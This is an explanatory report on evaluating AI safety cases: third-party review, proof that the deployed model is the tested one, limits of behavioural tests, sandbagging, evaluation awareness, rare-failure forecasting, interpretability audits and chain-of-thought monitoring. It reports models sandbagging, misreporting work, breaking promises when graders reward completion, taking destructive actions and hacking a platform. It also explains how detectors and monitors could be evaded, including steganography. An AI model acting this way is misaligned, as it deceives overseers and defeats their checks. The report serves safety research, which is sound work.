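Anthropic has given METR much more of this kind of access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR examined versions from February and March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later one. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's case did not review a second version.

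METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, finding that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

Reviewers have had varying amounts of access, even when the same reviewer assessed the same company. In its review before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The review was useful as a second opinion but fell well short of an audit.

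On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic reasoned that, because it can't make all its safety information public, outsiders should see the information and report what they conclude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

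METR published two documents from this work on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help competitors speed up their own work. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

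METR therefore knows far more about Anthropic than DeepMind's reviewers knew about DeepMind, but the public can check less of METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Its public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a critical report doesn't stop a release.

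Access lets METR gather evidence that outsiders can't get from a published paper. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. DeepMind's published safety case needed this kind of evidence about the company's own oversight but contained none.

### Proof that the tested system is the deployed one

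The public currently has no way to check which system a reviewer examined, and even a good review is worthless if it covers the wrong one. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that a model may change from one day to the next while keeping the same name. Outsiders also can't tell whether a published record of the tests is complete.

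Tang proposes three steps. First, the developer publishes a hash of each version it deploys. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The developer also runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which lets others repeat a test. Second, the developer runs the safety tests inside sealed hardware that records everything and certifies the record. Third, the developer deposits an identical copy of the model with a third party and commits in advance to when it will become public, for example once openly available models are already more capable in every dangerous respect. Once the model is public, anyone could confirm that the hash and the test records were genuine. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show that a particular model produced particular outputs without revealing the model.

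This would help with a problem DeepMind's reviewers raised, which is that test results for one version may not hold for the next. A changed hash would at least alert people that the evidence was out of date. But a hash of the model alone would cover only one of the reviewers' eleven components. Staff could make the deployed system more dangerous by changing the model's instructions, tools or permissions, without changing the hash. If only the company's own staff use a model, the public also wouldn't have a deployed copy to compare, so someone with inside access would have to make the check.

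## What tests of behaviour can and cannot establish

In a behavioural test, testers give a model some inputs and grade what it does with them. Developers use the results to support three claims that differ a great deal in strength:

1. The model cannot do the harmful thing.
2. The model does not do it when tested.
3. The model will not do it in use.

Tests of behaviour show roughly that a model does not misbehave when tested, and even that claim assumes that the grader recognises misbehaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a review of runs that graders had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The graders seemed at first to have bugs, because the model's account of its work looked honest. On closer inspection, the numbers the model said it had used differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered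 to what the code did.

To claim that a model cannot cause a particular harm, a developer needs three more premises. The test tasks must resemble the real harm closely enough that failing the tasks implies failing to cause the harm, the pass mark must be set at the right level, and the testers must have seen the model's best performance.

A developer can claim that a model will not cause harm in use even if it is capable of doing so. For tests to support this claim, the model must behave the same way whether or not it identifies a situation as a test. The test inputs must also resemble real ones and be numerous enough to catch failures that are rare in any one use but likely over billions of uses.

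### "Cannot": from a cyber risk to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through the premises of an argument that a model cannot make cyber attacks easier. They start from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They put no number on "unacceptable" because they don't think anyone can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold. They then narrow the claim in steps until a test score can support it.

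Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, from novel attacks. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency. They concede that harm could occur before monitoring detects it and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also can't recall a model it has released openly. So even this inability argument, one of the simplest in the field, depends partly on how the company behaves later.

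For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer has to test at least the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious worry for other attacks. This assumption is safer for people than for AI models, whose abilities can be uneven. A model might fail a beginner's exercise because it handles some tool badly, but still do well on an expert's task that doesn't need the tool.

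Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system and a computer can check the answer. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another exploiting them. The model may attempt them alone as an agent, or people may attempt them with its help. A developer may need both versions, since a skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than they would by chatting with the model.

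If the model scores below the apprentice's level every time, the argument proceeds back up the hierarchy. The low scores imply that the model lacks the skills the exercises measure, so it can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level. If the same is true for the other risk models, conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk. Each inference needs a side-claim, for example that the list of risk models is adequate even though governments keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues assume several side-claims without giving evidence, including that they have identified every way a test could understate a model's ability.

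The template suited the models of 2024 better than it suits the strongest current models. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page carried a report that OpenAI's models had passed what it described as the hardest UK cybersecurity test. Even with a well-completed template, a developer whose model can do that will struggle to argue that the model is unable to carry out conventional attacks.

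### Why a threshold needs its own evidence

A score of 30% on a set of hacking exercises doesn't show whether a model is dangerous unless testers also know how an apprentice and a non-expert with only a search engine would do on the same exercises. If non-experts solve 10% and apprentices 60%, the model's 30% may be reassuring, but it isn't if apprentices solve only 25%.

The best way to get these baselines is to have people attempt the exercises, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals who expect to make money. Expert estimates are cheaper but less direct. Developers also have a commercial incentive to pick exercises that the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice.

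They also rely on a safety margin to cover any ability that testers miss or that outsiders add later. The right size for that margin depends on how much ability testers usually miss, so anyone who sets it without that information is guessing.

### Elicitation sets only a lower bound

A model that solves a task has at least that much ability. Failure shows only that the model couldn't solve the task with the prompts, tools and instructions it was given, since better prompts, software that lets the model act as an agent, and further training on relevant examples can all raise scores greatly. Test results therefore give a lower bound on ability, but an argument that a model is unable to do something needs an upper bound.

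Goemans and colleagues try to close the gap with a stopping rule. Testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. Ideally they stop only when no known method would predictably produce a large improvement. The effort required depends on the attacker in the risk model, so a case about novices needs less elicitation than one about intelligence services.

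A plateau reached in this way is evidence, but only about the methods the testers knew. Someone may publish a better method after release. A government may also have training data that the developer can't get, such as a database of undisclosed software weaknesses.

### When the model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, also weakens the inference from low scores to a lack of ability. If the only problem is that testers are bad at drawing out a model's abilities, extra effort should raise a capable model's scores, so scores that level off low suggest that there is little left to find. A model that is hiding an ability could deliberately produce the same pattern. A low score is then almost as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, so it does little to tell them apart.

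In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do it. There is now some evidence of it in artificial settings. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model learned from the test materials that scoring too well would prevent its deployment. The released version underperformed in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% late in the training that built up its capabilities. Because the warning gave the model a stronger incentive than usual to sandbag, the figure doesn't show how often models sandbag on ordinary tests.

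The most informative study of whether testers can detect sandbagging is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five versions of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a password, so the researchers could confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some models odd habits to confuse the investigation. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

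The blue team first spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than guessing would have on average.

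More encouragingly, the study found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But this sometimes also improved the harmless models, so the blue team found it hard to tell the two kinds apart.

Those false alarms are less of a problem for an inability argument than they seem, because the developer only needs to know how well the model can perform and can use the higher score without working out why the original was low. Someone arguing that a model is trustworthy does need to know why, because deliberate underperformance would be a reason to distrust it.

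Taylor and colleagues warn against reading too much into the success of training, because a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms for its own reasons, which might also resist the training. Training the models on tasks where they weren't sandbagging didn't restore their performance on the others, so the method needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question being tested. In the study, a stronger model supplied the answers. For the most capable model, there may be no stronger model to supply them, and for some dangerous tasks there may be no human expert who can do the work either.

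### "Does not when tested": how models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It matters to a safety case because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use, or worse if it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

Researchers usually measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested by searching its reasoning for remarks about tests or by asking it directly. Such remarks are common enough to complicate testing. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers "I think you're testing me" and said it would prefer them to be honest about it. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the behaviour an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

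*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. It showed them a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a similar question about its own transcripts. The table gives results from 2025 and 2026.

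| Model | What researchers measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning about being tested, during scheming tests | Up to a third of runs | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Voiced suspicion during an automated assessment | About 13% of transcripts | Fortune |
| o3 | Reasoning about being in an alignment test, early and late in capability training | 2%, rising to 20.6% | Schoen and Nitishinskaya |
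| GPT-5.2 | Answering "test" when asked about transcripts of traditional tests | 98.9–100% | Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Answering "test" when asked about real conversations | 5.38% | Williams and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Telling tests from real use when asked (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.89 | Li and colleagues |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, since even one model's rate depends on the test, but scores within Li and colleagues' benchmark can be compared. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest score in its family. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from near-zero awareness of being tested to almost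 the level of American ones within a few months.

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (3 December 2026). A model that notices may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

A test that a model recognises may still be informative, because much of the recognition is superficial. GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model that can classify a transcript as a test or real use when asked may also never consider the question while it is working. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Nobody has checked whether models do answer honestly, and a scheming model would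 have a reason to hide what it recognises.

Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests presented AI agents with warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right choice less often in the tests than in real use, whereas most people worry that models behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

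In a scenario that tempts models to cheat, peralice added one line telling them that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The finding for Fable 5.2 is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, though it may look like a counter-example, because the added line also hinted at the purpose of the test. The finding comes from a couple of days' work that peralice calls very tentative.

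A test that understates a model's safety is less dangerous than one that overstates it, but a safety case can't simply count the error as a safety margin. The direction of the error depends on what each model infers about each test, and the next model may infer something different.

### Scheming tests and the anti-scheming experiment

Evaluation awareness is most troublesome in tests for scheming, because a schemer would have a motive to behave well whenever it suspected a test. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues, led from the testing organisation Apollo Research, sketched how a developer could use tests in a safety case about scheming. The developer could argue that the model is unable to scheme, that it is unable to cause harm by scheming, or that the safeguards would hold even if it tried. The group said at the time that nobody could confidently satisfy many of the assumptions behind these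 arguments. Google DeepMind's published case was an inability argument.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to reason from written rules against covert behaviour, then tested it in situations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, fell from 13% to 0.4%. Taken at face value, this means the training removed about 97% of the covert behaviour.

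Training may produce a drop like that by making the model less inclined to act covertly, or by making it better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. The experimenters could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the improvement. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert behaviour goes up when researchers remove this awareness and down when they add it. The rate in real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, could therefore be higher than 0.4%, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

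Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test only if it writes that suspicion down. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, an agent records values that exceed a permitted limit and has an incentive to falsify the log. Late in capability training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9%. By release, after alignment training, these rates had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to act honestly for the right reasons or learned not to mention the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to distinguish these explanations. Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, which doesn't depend on what it writes.

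A later Apollo and OpenAI experiment tests a model's motives by changing its beliefs. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Both then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that they had to edit to complete their task. A late training version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

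If a model's honesty depends that heavily on its beliefs about grading, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't expect to be graded. However, the researchers studied an unfinished version of o3, so the numbers don't describe the version the public used.

### "Will not in use": how many clean tests would be enough

Even if awareness of being tested did not affect a model's behaviour, and test inputs were a fair sample of real ones, a developer would need many tests to show that failures are rare. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ for small *p*. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

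If a model passes a thousand tests without a failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Even a rate of one in a million wouldn't be reassuring for a popular product, because the model would fail about a thousand times a day if it had a billion interactions a day.

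Buhl, Sett and colleagues' objective is a yearly probability below 10⁻⁷ of a mass-casualty event. A billion interactions a day is 3.65 × 10¹¹ a year. If any of them could trigger the event, the probability per interaction must stay below 10⁻⁷ divided by 3.65 × 10¹¹, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. Dividing 3 by that number gives roughly 10¹⁹ clean tests.

A developer can reduce the number of tests needed by using other evidence. Suppose it could show that only one interaction in a million offers any opportunity for such an event, and could test those situations directly. It would then need about 10¹³ tests without a failure. If separate safeguards stopped all but one in a thousand of the remaining failures, it would need about 10¹⁰. That is still far too many for elaborate tests, and each reduction depends on a new claim that needs its own evidence. For example, the developer would have to show that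 the safeguards don't tend to fail in the same situations as the model.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question aren't ten thousand independent tests if the model handles them all the same way. Random tests also don't account for an attacker who keeps searching until something works.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to learn more from each test by estimating how close the model came to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer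 to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those small probabilities to predict what will happen with many more requests. The method has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
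3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one request in, say, 100,000 would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about rare extremes. It holds if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts of the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method were too low 72% of the time.

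The forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test data. With that range, a developer could extrapolate from a million test requests to a billion, which is only one day's use at the rate assumed above. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. It does not account for an attacker who learns from failed attempts, or for a kind of request that was missing from the tests.

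Angell and colleagues use fewer samples to measure small probabilities of harmful answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from the copy. Then they weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the copy. If the original is a thousand times less likely than the copy to give an answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling, which used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

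This works only if the altered copy can produce every harmful answer the original can, and an automatic judge can recognise harm in a single answer. A harmful plan that an agent carries out over several weeks would be much harder to score. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

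Williams and colleagues at OpenAI address the difference between tests and real use more directly by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. The prompts come from real users, so the new model has few clues that it is in a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

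The study compared predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour using around 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The method also correctly predicted whether the rate of some kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. However, when all 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 were scored together, the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst prediction for that model, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched.

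The method is useful for common problems but weak for catastrophic ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the previous model didn't have.

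### What evaluation science would have to deliver

To argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, developers need a record of how much pre-release tests understate ability. They could compare the pre-release scores of models already in use with the best scores anyone got from those models on the same tasks in the year after release. With enough models, the comparison would show how large a safety margin should be. The thresholds also need better human baselines, and Goemans and colleagues ask for tests tied more closely to specific risk models.

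Methods for detecting sandbagging need to be tested in much larger blind trials. The AI Security Institute's study had only four sandbagging models, even counting its practice round. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than one sandbagger in 20, researchers would have to catch about 60 in a row. Those models should include some that underperform for strategic reasons and resist retraining, and the method should work without correct answers for the models to copy.

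For "does not when tested", researchers need tests that models can't distinguish from real use, and they need to measure how much behaviour changes when models' beliefs about the test change. OpenAI's simulations come close for ordinary chat. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had an AI system imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When that system had enough information about the original session, another model asked to pick out the real version chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. But ordinary work rarely gives a model a chance to do something catastrophic, so researchers still have to add such a chance without making the situation look staged.

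To support a "will not in use" claim, developers would have to publish predicted failure rates before each release and compare them with the actual rates afterwards. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track the gap between tests and real use at OpenAI. Repeated over many releases, such checks would show how reliable forecasts of frequent, mild failures are. Developers cannot wait for catastrophes to check forecasts of severe failures, so they would also need evidence that severe failures follow the same statistical pattern as mild ones, including when an attacker is searching for severe failures.

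## What interpretability would have to deliver

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations in order to explain or predict its behaviour. It might supply evidence that a model can't adjust as easily as it can adjust its answers in a test. The argument for needing it has three premises:

1. A capable enough schemer would pass any behavioural test that it recognised.
2. To deceive people, the model has to represent the truth or its plan somewhere in its computations.
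3. Those computations are harder to disguise than answers are.

The first premise has a good deal of support, since the strongest models often recognise when they are being tested. The second is plausible for deliberate lying, but less so for a model that does harm through a habit it never represents as a plan.

The third premise is the weakest, because training can distort internal evidence even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose a developer scans each version of a model with a deception detector and retrains any version it flags. The retraining may remove the deception, or it may remove only the pattern the detector responds to. The developer can't tell which happened from the detector alone, because it stops flagging the model in both cases.

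A reader of a 2024 safety case sketch from Anthropic suggested an easy way to test whether models can deliberately suppress the internal patterns a detector relies on. Researchers had already isolated Claude's internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. They could ask Claude to write a San Francisco travel guide while activating that pattern as little as possible, then check whether larger models do this better. If they do, detectors will probably become less reliable as models improve.

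### Three uses in a safety case

The easiest use of internal evidence is to detect a bad property that someone has already described, such as lying to users. A detector that misses many cases can still be useful, because each hit gives the developer something to investigate by other means.

Developers could also use internal evidence to check whether other evidence is sound. If a model fails a hacking test, they could look for signs of the correct answer in its internal representations. After it passes an honesty test, they could suppress its internal representation of being tested and rerun the test. The search is fairly narrow because it starts with a particular result and a particular doubt about it.

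Showing that a model has no bad properties is far harder, because the evidence is only that a detector found nothing. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and their detector never raises a false alarm. If the detector misses half of all schemers, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 5%. If it misses one in twenty, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the miss rate for real schemers, because nobody has a collection of them to test on.

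The developer needs coverage as well. A detector that catches lies to users may miss a model that quietly weakens a piece of code. To argue that a problem is absent, the developer has to say how much of the model it examined and why the rest can't contain the problem.

The AI Security Institute has also considered using interpretability to remove misalignment. A developer who does that should keep a second detector out of training, because the one used in training may no longer be an independent check.

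### The main tools

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The main interpretability tools read or change these numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, and a high score counts as a detection. Probes need so little compute that developers could run them on every conversation. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not be using it. A probe for scheming would also need examples of scheming, which researchers have to stage.

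Even probes for ordinary misuse need careful design and training. Google DeepMind has deployed them in its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they generalised broadly only with both the right architecture and varied training data. Pairing them with a language model prompted to judge the conversation gave the best accuracy for the compute used.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody has labelled in advance. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate the model's activations *a* as a weighted sum of features *d* from a large dictionary, *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where almost all the weights *f* are zero for any given input. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text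 that activates it.

The sum is only approximate, so something the autoencoder fails to reconstruct could still affect the model's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists features that never activate, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. The last problem makes safety cases harder because two honest analysts could produce different inventories of the same model's features.

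Circuit tracing goes further by examining how features produce an answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a computation instead of reconstructing its result. They trace how one feature influences the next, then change features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as predicted. The resulting diagram usually explains one answer to one prompt, so it is useful for investigating an incident but far from a description of the whole model.

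Steering directly tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behavior. Researchers compute the direction by subtracting the activations for one kind of prompt from those for a contrasting kind, then add it to the model's activations as it runs. If adding an "honesty" direction makes the model more honest, the direction is related to honesty. Adding it can also make the model say false things.

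### Audits with a known answer

To measure a miss rate, researchers need models that hide something the researchers already know about. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. The three teams that could examine both the model's internals and its training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

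The auditing exercise showed that a hidden aim can be found, but it didn't show that interpretability made the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data. It tested only one model with one hidden aim, and the same auditors can't repeat it once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got round this by using many models and an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalised confessions.

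The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each target model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. It had a second AI model write many openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

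Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stricter training, internal tools lowered the investigator's success by between three and four percentage points. Honesty steering cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have.

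The investigator, Haiku 4.5, caused some of the failures. In one model that faked solutions to coding problems, the sparse autoencoder turned up features about competitive programming, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In another model, the same tool raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two of the tools without access to the model's internals reached 15. Haiku 4.5 is weak by current standards, and a better investigator might get more from the internal tools.

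Even so, these results are a poor basis for claiming that a model has no such behaviour. In the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, the investigator found the behaviour only 22.2% of the time, averaged across tools. Every model in the benchmark had such a behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this sort may leave clearer traces than a bad tendency that emerges during a model's normal training.

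### What developers have asked of it and used it for

In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic published three sketches of what a safety case might contain once models were capable of sophisticated sabotage. One relied on interpretability, one on control and one on the incentives that training gives a model. Grosse said that none of them fully dealt with the risk.

The sketches were written as if the work had already succeeded, and they set a demanding standard for validation. Anthropic imagined having run contests in which a red team tried to build a misaligned model that could defect in a specific situation but still pass the tests. One example was a sleeper agent, which behaves well until it meets a particular trigger. AuditBench is fairly close to such a contest, although most of its hidden behaviours are much milder than sabotage.

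*Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* points out that Anthropic left interpretability out of its 2025 pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, which METR reviewed. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025), who works at Anthropic, describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people. Bowman concluded that the usual plan of building a case on separate pillars of capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models. Interpretability would mainly support the alignment pillar.

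Internal evidence has since appeared in system cards, mostly to explain behaviour that testers had already seen. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports interpretability evidence that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This is a good use of the tools, because an outside observer can't easily tell a knowing violation from a mistake. But this finding counts against the model, and developers still have no comparable way to use internal evidence to argue that a model is trustworthy.

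### Written reasoning as a separate source

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. This text is easier to read than activations, and on hard problems the model may need it to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, calls the chance to monitor chains of thought "new and fragile" in its subtitle.

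It has practical value. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, had it been running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for relying on such a system:

- The model writes down its reasoning, and needs to do so for complex tasks.
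- People can read the text.
- The text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
- The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
- The monitor does better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

A model's written reasoning can fail to reflect its computation in three ways. The model may settle on an answer first and then make up a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing but make little use of the words. Or it may hide information in its choice of words (steganography).

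Each failure needs its own test. To detect invented justifications, researchers plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the model mentions it. To check whether the written reasoning matters to the answer, they alter or remove some of it and see whether performance drops. To look for hidden information, they reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. A drop in performance would then suggest that the exact wording mattered. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

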